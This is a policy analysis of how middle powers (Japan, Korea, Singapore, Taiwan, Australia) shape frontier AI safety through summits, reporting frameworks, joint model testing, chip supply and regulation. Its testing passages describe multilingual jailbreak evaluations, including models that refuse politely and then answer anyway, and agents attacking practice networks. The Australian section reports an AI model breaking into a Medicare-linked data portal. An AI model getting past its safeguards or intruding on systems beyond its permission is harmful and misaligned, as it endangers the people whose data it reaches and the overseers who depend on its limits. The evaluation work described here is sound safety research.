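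TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate is probably the closest parallel to a bad result from a frontier safety test. It concerned an event that had not happened at the plant, experts disagreed about it, and acting on it would have been expensive. TEPCO's request for more research sounded reasonable at the time. A developer whose model seems able to help make a pathogen could make the same request, and the testers may not know whether the result would apply outside the laboratory. The regulator therefore has to decide before the test whether the model can be released while experts disagree about the result.

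## What these governments have contributed to international AI safety

Since 2023, Japan, Korea and Singapore have each tried to agree with others on what safety tests should measure and how companies should respond to bad results. A government can do this even without a frontier developer at home. The Seoul summit probably did the most to change what developers do, because it got companies to write safety plans they might not have written otherwise. Singapore and Japan have also helped build shared testing methods. Most of the other contributions are non-binding texts.

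### The promise companies made in Seoul

Korea and Britain co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. They promised to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining what they would do if a model crossed one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Article 32 of Korea's later AI Basic Act does not set a point at which developers must stop.

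The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten from the original sixteen signatories and two from the later four. METR had also counted twelve in March, so no company that had missed the deadline published a framework in those nine months.

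Six of the other eight signatories, including France's Mistral and all three from China, had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. In June 2026 Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has experts grade nine developers for the index.

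The summit can account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is fairly good evidence that the promise influenced them.

The companies' frameworks are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework got 34 percent, the worst 8 percent and the median 18 percent. These standards are harsh for a young field, and the scores cover only the written frameworks, not how the companies acted. However, a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so gaps in the science don't fully explain the low scores.

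Many of the frameworks also let companies decide later whether to take major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues found such steps qualified by phrases like "may consider". Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules. Pausing is the hardest part of the Seoul promise, and the Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

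Some of what companies promised at the Seoul summit has become law elsewhere. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give officials a framework. Mistral signed, so it may have to show officials a framework that it hasn't shown the public. Lawmakers might have done this without the summit, since the idea dates from 2023. Still, by the time they acted, the summit had made it normal for a developer to have such a document.

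It did less for Korea's own developers. Naver published a framework that covers loss of control and misuse and specifies when Naver would halt a deployment, but METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting development in it. No signatory leads any of the three teams left in Korea's national model contest. MSIT could easily have made signing a condition of entry.

### Japan's code and the reports that nobody checks

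As chair of the G7, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. By the end of that year, the group had agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The code included no way to show who followed it, so the G7 turned to the OECD, which launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

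| Country of the reporting organisation | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Singapore and Taiwan | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The increase equals the number of French reports, ten. France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted the launch of a revised questionnaire that May. Japan had the most reports in the first year. Governments that care about the process seem mainly to bring in their own companies. The only two organisations to report from Korea are a private school, Fayston Preparatory, and a small company, By My Side Labs, so the Korean government evidently hasn't tried very hard to recruit participants.

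Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported, which matters more than the total number of organisations that have. Meta and xAI had not reported by June 2026. When it launched the new version, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, but only about 20 of them had reports published by 19 November. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral are among those missing, though they may be late.

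Even a complete set of reports would be hard to use. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on particular models. Most didn't distinguish what a company was already doing from what it planned to do. They described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, so a reader can't tell whether one company checks for biological misuse more carefully than another.

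The new questionnaire separates model developers, application developers and deployers, and it covers agents. This should make the reports easier to compare, but nobody checks them. Companies that took part strongly oppose any ranking because it could penalise honesty, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Their concern is reasonable while the reports are unverified, because a company that admits to a weakness would rank below one that hides it. Outside checks would remove most of that concern.

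It is uncertain whether reporting changes what companies do. Some participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what, which is a useful but modest effect. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful comparison with climate policy. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers. But that rule was compulsory, and emissions are measured in tonnes, which anyone can compare.

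Saeri and colleagues also give a reason to doubt open-ended disclosure. They read the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample excludes several leading developers that weren't publicly listed, which may discuss misalignment more. Still, companies that can choose which risks to discuss seem to choose familiar ones. Requiring participants to address each item on a fixed list of severe risks would improve the Hiroshima reports more than adding another fifty participants would.

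### Testing the same model in different countries

The national AI safety institutes have done more practical work together. Their network first met in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It has run three joint tests, each partly to check whether testers in different countries would get the same result.

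| Date | What they tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented facts and languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, Japan, Britain |
| July 2025 | Agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Britain, Singapore, Japan |

The first test used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and showed that small differences in method could change the scores. For example, one tester might run the full model and another a compressed version to save computing power, but both would report their results as "Llama 3.1".

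For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Japanese, Korean, Malay and Telugu, and gave them to two open models. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people then checked its judgments. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed, and how often they disagreed depended on the language.

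This disagreement matters because testers may be tempted to leave all the marking to an AI judge. If a model opens with a polite refusal in Korean and then answers the question anyway, a judge that overlooks the answer would record a refusal, and the institute would report that a failed safeguard had worked. Literal translation is also a problem because a prompt about a crime may make little sense in a country with different banks or laws. The testers concluded that they needed translations that fit the culture, clearer instructions for reviewers and more checks on the AI judge.

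Agents are even harder to test because they take many steps and use tools. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity, which the EU's AI Office helped to run, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in the scores. An agent that fails to break into a practice network in 20 steps might succeed in 50, so two testers who set different limits could reach opposite conclusions. An agent can also fail because the practice network is broken, and testers who don't read the log could mistake that failure for evidence that the agent is safe.

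Any rule based on test results depends on solving these problems. If Korea's institute found that a model had crossed a threshold and Japan's found that it hadn't, the developer would cite Japan's result. The network has started to write down common methods. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement, including that testers should check the quality of their results, report uncertainty and consider different languages (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). A first guide to best practice followed when the members met in Seoul that summer. It covers choosing a test, matching the settings and scoring, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping logs (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guide is for outside testers, so a small institute or a private firm could use it instead of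 inventing its own methods.

No developer is publicly known to have changed or delayed a model because of a joint test. The tests were not really meant to do that, and testing open models after release could not have stopped their release. The United States, home to most frontier developers, is also not on the published lists of participants in the second and third tests.

At a meeting hosted by the American institute in December 2025, the members changed their group's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent body, stated afterwards that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Dropping the word "safety" may have helped to keep the Americans involved. If so, the change was probably worth it, because safety rules depend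 most on good measurement and the network had little power anyway. But the new focus makes the members less likely to ever agree on what test score indicates too much danger. They plan to work on AI agents next.

### Why Taiwan is missing

Despite its chip industry, Taiwan doesn't belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. The members have given no public reason. The obvious explanation is diplomatic, since none of the ten members formally recognises Taiwan as a state and China objects when Taiwan joins intergovernmental bodies. Taiwan also has no body called an AI safety institute, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some members take part through other government offices.

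Organisations can submit a report under the Hiroshima AI Process only if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. Taiwan meets none of these conditions, so its companies appear to be ineligible.

Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center can still use the network's published guide, so being outside the network limits its contact with other testers more than its access to methods. It would hear later about faults that other institutes had found but not yet published. Taiwan already belongs to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, alongside China, as "Chinese Taipei", and a technical network could admit its testers as observers under a similar name.

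### Singapore's research agenda and its neighbours

Singapore brought Chinese and American experts together on AI safety in 2025, when the Seoul commitments were already facing problems. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers, officials and company staff, contributed to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. IMDA officials describe it in the OECD's *Strengthening global AI Safety*.

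The document divides the research into three parts. The first is assessing risk, which includes making measurements precise and repeatable and helping outsiders audit them. The second is building systems that people can trust, which involves specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does. The third is control, which covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves, along with research on how society can withstand the damage.

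This is a sensible list, and the joint tests show why repeatable measurement belongs on it. But it was easy to agree on because the experts did not bind their governments, and a company could endorse every priority without delaying a model. The agreement also doesn't show that anyone did research they wouldn't have done otherwise. Joint projects between Chinese and American laboratories, or grants that cite the list, would be better evidence of that. The meeting may still have been worthwhile if it gave researchers contacts in rival countries whom they can call about alarming test results.

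Singapore also chairs the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) working group on AI governance, which has produced a voluntary guide for companies and extended it to generative AI. A ready-made guide helps countries with few AI specialists, and companies benefit from similar advice across the region. Like Singapore's own guidance, the guide is aimed at firms that use AI rather than at frontier developers. Singapore's red-teaming challenges do more to reach frontier developers, because they expose weaknesses that a developer in California can then fix.

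### Military AI and the summits of 2026

Korea and the Netherlands started a separate series of meetings on military AI. Singapore was among the co-hosts of the second, held in Seoul in September 2024. Of the 96 countries present, 61 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*). The 61 countries agreed, on a non-binding basis, that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons (Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024).

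| Meeting | Countries endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The nuclear passage was probably not the reason China refused, since the Chinese and American presidents agreed on the same principle two months after the Seoul meeting.

Support shrank at the A Coruña summit in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries signed the declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's website later reached 45 countries, including Japan, Korea and Singapore. The declaration affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and calls for risk assessments and robust testing, but it leaves out human control over nuclear weapons. This was a step back, because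 the United States had accepted that principle in Seoul. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals.

Korea and the Netherlands also sponsored United Nations resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The UN process reaches more countries than the summits do, but its wording is even weaker. Korea could set firmer rules at home by making human responsibility and testing compulsory in its planned law on defence AI.

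Civilian safety work also continued in 2026, much of it alongside larger events. During the India AI Impact Summit in February, the heads of the institutes discussed the future of their network, and Japan's communications ministry and the OECD co-hosted a 55-minute session on reporting under the Hiroshima process. The revised questionnaire appeared on the margins of a G7 ministers' meeting. None of this placed new obligations on frontier developers. The next summit's host could start by setting a new deadline for the Seoul signatories that have not yet published a framework, since the first deadline seems to have prompted several of the largest companies to publish theirs.

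## How much leverage middle powers have over frontier AI

A middle power can probably get a frontier developer to report accidents or allow outside tests, but it would struggle to stop one from training or releasing a model. Japan, Korea and Taiwan make parts that every leading developer needs, but this gives them less leverage than it might seem to, because withholding the parts would hurt all three countries badly and they rely on the United States for frontier models and much of their defence.

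### Restrain, advise or stay close to Washington

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, is among the most hopeful about coalitions. It argues that a halt could work without every country joining, provided the members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that members cap the FLOP used in training, ban the most dangerous research, and verify both by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. But the United States and China would lead this coalition, so middle powers couldn't carry out the plan alone.

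Other advocates of a halt propose an agreement that would start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware to outsiders, restrict imports of outsiders' AI services, and increase the penalties as a country crossed agreed red lines, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence against the research.

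Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore, together with the European Union, Britain, Canada and Australia, produce roughly 30 percent of the world's output but have less than 10 percent of its people, so they would need India or several other large countries to meet the population condition. Keeping the members together while Washington offered each of them a separate deal would probably be a bigger problem.

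A more modest view is that middle powers should contribute expertise and build their own capacity. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, as Britain's technology secretary, said the country would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this shouldn't weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends pooling money for computing, large training runs and testing, and having governments commit to buy the results. It advises against using chip supplies as leverage.

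Several other proposals are mainly about capacity. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) supports a charter between Canada and the European Union on critical technologies and AI governance. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada put AI to practical use faster. These plans might make the countries richer and harder to coerce, but they would do little to restrain a developer in California.

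Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected calls for a new AI law in a BBC interview in December 2026, partly because it might cost Britain its access to frontier models, according to Jin Kwang-sung's report on the interview (2026). He also doubted that one country could achieve much alone while the United States led and China followed. British officials fear, more specifically, that Washington might limit the models Britain's AI Security Institute can test before release if Britain copied European rules. Reynolds has other reasons to avoid a quarrel with American companies, since he also wants more data centres in Britain, but the fear is plausible.

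### Why it is hard to withhold chips

The case for a coalition depends mostly on how few companies make the hardware. The shares below are approximate figures for 2025.

| Company | Product | Share of world market | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Chips made under contract for other companies | 70% of revenue | Samsung, Intel |
| SK Hynix (Korea) | High-bandwidth memory | 55–60% of revenue | Samsung and America's Micron, about a fifth each |
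| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the pattern | 90% | Screen (Japan) |
| Lasertec (Japan) | Machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to inspect the masks for advanced chips | Nearly all | Less direct inspection methods |

Taiwan's TSMC makes perhaps 90 percent of the most advanced chips. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data about as fast as the processor can use it. Without this memory, a processor is of little use for training. If Taiwan stopped delivering chips and Korea stopped delivering memory, American developers would soon have almost no new chips.

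If Taiwan stopped exporting AI chips, developers could still use the ones they already have. A developer whose stock of chips doubles every year would have about 16 percent fewer than planned after a three-month embargo, and it could continue training with the rest. Customers in North America provided about three-quarters of TSMC's 2025 revenue of roughly $120 billion, so the embargo would cost TSMC more than $20 billion in delayed or lost sales. An embargo would have to last much longer to stop frontier training, and Taiwan would continue to lose revenue during that time.

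Taiwan also relies on American weapons to deter China, and Korea and Japan host tens of thousands of American troops, so Washington could respond to an embargo in many areas besides AI. Brookings expects that even a cautious coalition might face licence conditions on advanced processors, stricter cloud contracts or tariffs on semiconductors.

Japan's leverage is also awkward to use, because Tokyo Electron sells to chip factories, and the most important ones are in Taiwan and Korea. A Japanese embargo would hurt TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix before it affected any AI laboratory. It would also take effect slowly, since the machines already in those factories would keep working until they needed parts or repairs.

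Japan tried something similar in July 2019. During a dispute over wartime labour, it tightened controls on exports to Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays. Korean firms found other suppliers and developed substitutes, production continued, and some Japanese exporters lost business. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023. The precedent is discouraging, though it is only one case and chemicals are easier to replace than TSMC's factories.

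China's controls on rare earths are a more encouraging example for advocates of a coalition. In 2025 China restricted exports of these metals, which American manufacturers need for magnets, and the United States made trade concessions within months. But China doesn't depend on the United States for its defence, and rare earths are a tiny part of its economy. Taiwan relies on the United States for protection more than on any other country, and restricting chip exports to put pressure on it would mean giving up sales from TSMC, Taiwan's most important company.

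Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed a bargain instead of an immediate embargo. Middle powers would keep supplying chips and supporting American foreign policy, and the United States would guarantee them access to frontier models. If the United States broke the deal, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought also suggests that, much later, allies could demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States cut off their access.

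Taiwan's chips matter most, but Taiwan is the least able to make a believable threat to sell them to China, because China claims the island as its own territory. Korea and Japan could make the threat more convincingly, though they too would be helping a government they regard as a military danger. Carrying out the threat would be worse for safety than making it, because China's developers could then train larger models while American developers kept their existing chips. Forethought acknowledges that threatening to sell to China is well outside what governments would currently consider.

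Governments would give up less if they used their position to ask for information. Taiwan, for example, could require TSMC to report large orders of AI processors, and ask designers such as Nvidia to say where the finished chips end up. This would help other governments notice a training run, though it wouldn't stop one. Taiwan would do best to start soon, because TSMC is building advanced factories in Arizona and Taiwan's share of production will probably fall as they open.

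### Whether a developer would leave a country

Market access is a weaker form of leverage than chips, but governments can use it without severely damaging their own economies. Companies sometimes respond to regulation by limiting what they offer. In August 2023 Meta blocked news on its services in Canada rather than pay publishers, although Google agreed to pay them C$100 million a year. In 2024 Meta also withheld some of its AI models from the European Union because it considered the EU's rules unpredictable.

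Frontier AI companies often comply with regulators' demands. When Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access within a month, after adding an age check and clearer privacy information. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't meet the planned AI rules, but he withdrew the remark within days.

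Whether a company accepts a rule or withdraws seems to depend heavily on what each would cost it. Meta could drop news in Canada and keep the rest of its service there, but OpenAI had little to offer Italians besides ChatGPT. An independent safety test would probably cost a frontier developer much less than losing a rich country's market, particularly if it already runs similar tests itself. A company would therefore be unlikely to leave Japan over such a test.

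A middle power has little leverage to delay a frontier model's worldwide launch. Suppose a developer earns 2 percent of its revenue in Korea, and Korean law makes it wait a month for test results before releasing a new model there. Delaying the launch only in Korea would cost the developer about one-fiftieth as much as delaying it worldwide, so it would launch everywhere else on time. Someone abroad could then use the model to make a pathogen that reached Korea. The test would still be useful outside Korea, because the model is the same everywhere and other governments could read the results.

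Countries would have more leverage if they acted together. Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that a company could dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to dismiss those of a bloc. If countries that together provided 30 percent of a developer's revenue required the same test before launch, the developer might find it simpler to delay the launch everywhere. The countries would need to agree on the test and accept each other's results, which is less demanding than an embargo. They would also have to resist allowing early launches to attract investment.

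### What expertise and invitations can achieve

Good testers can tell a government things it would otherwise learn only from the developer. Jin reports that Britain's institute recently found that two new OpenAI tools had passed the institute's hardest cryptography test in five hours. Results like this are useful to every country with encrypted records, even one without a frontier developer.

Testing expertise gives governments limited leverage because their testers need the developers' permission, and perhaps Washington's. If officials soften their criticism to keep that permission, the expertise becomes another form of dependence. A legal right to test models before they go on sale would help, but only for models the developer wants to sell in that country.

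Hosting a summit can produce promises, as it did in Seoul, but the host doesn't control what the other participants want. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set AI rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada was in favour but that nothing binding followed. Middle powers might gain influence by joining such a coalition, but they would have less freedom to set rules that Washington disliked.

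### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans. The models returned on 1 July.

The episode made a theoretical worry real for Korea. Ha Jung-woo, who helps run Korea's AI strategy committee, warned in August that such controls could return at any time. Nam reports that Ha thought unequal access to leading models could create gaps between countries' capabilities, and that Korea therefore had to be able to build frontier models itself. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) made a broader case for sovereign AI in February, before the controls.

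The controls are good evidence that a country needs a fallback, but weaker evidence that the fallback has to be at the frontier. A hospital or bank that lost its best model for 19 days could have managed with a slightly worse one, such as an open model already on its own machines. A permanent ban would be more serious, especially for cyber defence, where a defender with an older model might face an attacker with a newer one.

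A Korean model would also depend on American technology, because Korea plans to train it on Nvidia chips. So would the models that Noetra, a new Japanese company, is developing for robots. Brookings expects Noetra to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Owning chips is still more secure than subscribing to an American model. The US government cut off Anthropic's models almost at once, but it can't easily switch off processors that Korea already owns, even though it can block further shipments.

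### Whether more frontier developers make safety harder

Each additional frontier developer is another company that could release a dangerous model or let attackers steal it. If each developer independently had a 2 percent chance of a serious failure each year, the annual chance of at least one failure would be about 10 percent with five developers and about 15 percent with eight. These numbers are invented, and real failures wouldn't be independent because companies copy each other's methods. But a newcomer trying to catch up may well be more careless than the leaders.

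Competition could also make existing developers hurry. Forethought lists this among the drawbacks of stronger middle powers, along with a greater risk of war and more difficulty controlling bioweapons. But it also argues that the world would be less exposed to a failure of the American political system, and that more governments could press for a slowdown.

Korea could at least enforce its laws against a Korean frontier developer. MSIT could inspect the developer's offices and order it to stop, which it can't realistically do to a company in California. Korean officials would also learn more about how frontier training works. These advantages depend on MSIT's willingness to restrain its own project, and they would largely disappear if the developer released its model for anyone to download.

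On balance, another frontier developer probably makes safety harder. The effect would be small if Korea stayed a year behind, because similar models would already be available elsewhere. It would be much larger if Korea caught up, as its government wants. Brookings, citing Korean ministry figures, reports that eight notable models came from Korea in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, so Korea is already a distant third by that measure.

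### American pressure on digital rules

The United States also uses trade to discourage rules it dislikes. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. That November, Korea promised in a joint statement with the United States that its rules on digital services, including those for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

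A safety test that applies equally to every developer is easier to defend than a tax on American companies. But for now, the only models likely to exceed Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP are foreign, and mostly American, so the US government could argue that this neutral rule discriminates in practice. Lowering the threshold to the European level of 10²⁵ would probably bring in some Korean developers, which could improve safety and make the rule easier to defend in trade talks.

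The United States can also put pressure on cooperation between middle powers. Japan and Korea belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners they couldn't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a Chinese organisation, and it isn't clear whether anyone sent the letter. But a safety coalition that put conditions on chip sales could easily fit the same description.

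In November 2026 Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to the Lowy Institute. Other countries could still use the models but would lose the jobs and construction. They would also lose some leverage, because a government has more power over computers in its own territory than over computers in the United States. Forethought had recommended offering to host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access.

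Canada seems to have adapted to this by avoiding a general AI law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how it combines domestic capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues. American pressure may be one reason, but Canada also wants to build an AI industry, and the two reasons would be hard to separate.

### Australia and the advantage of having no champion

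Australia, by contrast, plans to impose binding duties on frontier developers. In September 2026 OpenAI told the government that in June one of its models had broken into a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government thought the company had disclosed too little, as Kim Dong-won reports, and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced the duties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

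| | Korea's Article 32 | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with almost no enforcement until at least January 2027 | Announced, with thresholds and dates undecided |
| Who assesses the model | The developer | Independent evaluators |
| Accidents | Report within 24 hours, under a draft notice | Rapid compulsory report, with no published deadline |
| Enforcement | MSIT, which also promotes AI | A new dedicated regulator |
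| Penalty | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order | "Significant" penalties, with criminal ones under consideration |

The Australian plan is stronger on nearly every point, though strict rules are easier to announce than to pass. It requires security controls during development, which could be hard to enforce for models developed in America. Independent evaluation is the most valuable part because it doesn't leave developers to judge their own models.

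Australia has no frontier developer of its own to protect, which may have helped, but it does have other interests at stake. In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese invited frontier investors while setting conditions on access to the Australian market, as Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* explains. *AI in Australia's interests*, a government release by Charlton, Albanese and Ayres, promises both to capture the opportunity and to keep Australians safe. Officials have pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models in the country "as a matter of urgency", judging by Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026).

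In other countries, too, having a national AI champion doesn't reliably predict whether the government regulates. Singapore has no frontier champion and no general AI law. Korea has several aspiring champions and passed a binding law, and Japan is planning penalties while it subsidises its own developers. The European Union regulates frontier models even though France has Mistral. But in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of such models, and Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules. Champions may therefore be more likely to weaken a law than to prevent it.

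The break-in probably explains Australia's decision better than its lack of a champion. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the announcement came amid wider unease after a series of hacking incidents involving AI companies. Australia had recently banned children under 16 from major social media services, and the companies stayed, so ministers had reason to think foreign firms would accept strict conditions.

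If Australia persuaded an American company to train frontier models there, Australia's regulator would gain power over the models' development as well as their sale. It could inspect the computers and perhaps stop a training run. But the government would risk losing jobs and investment by using these powers, which would make its position more like Korea's.
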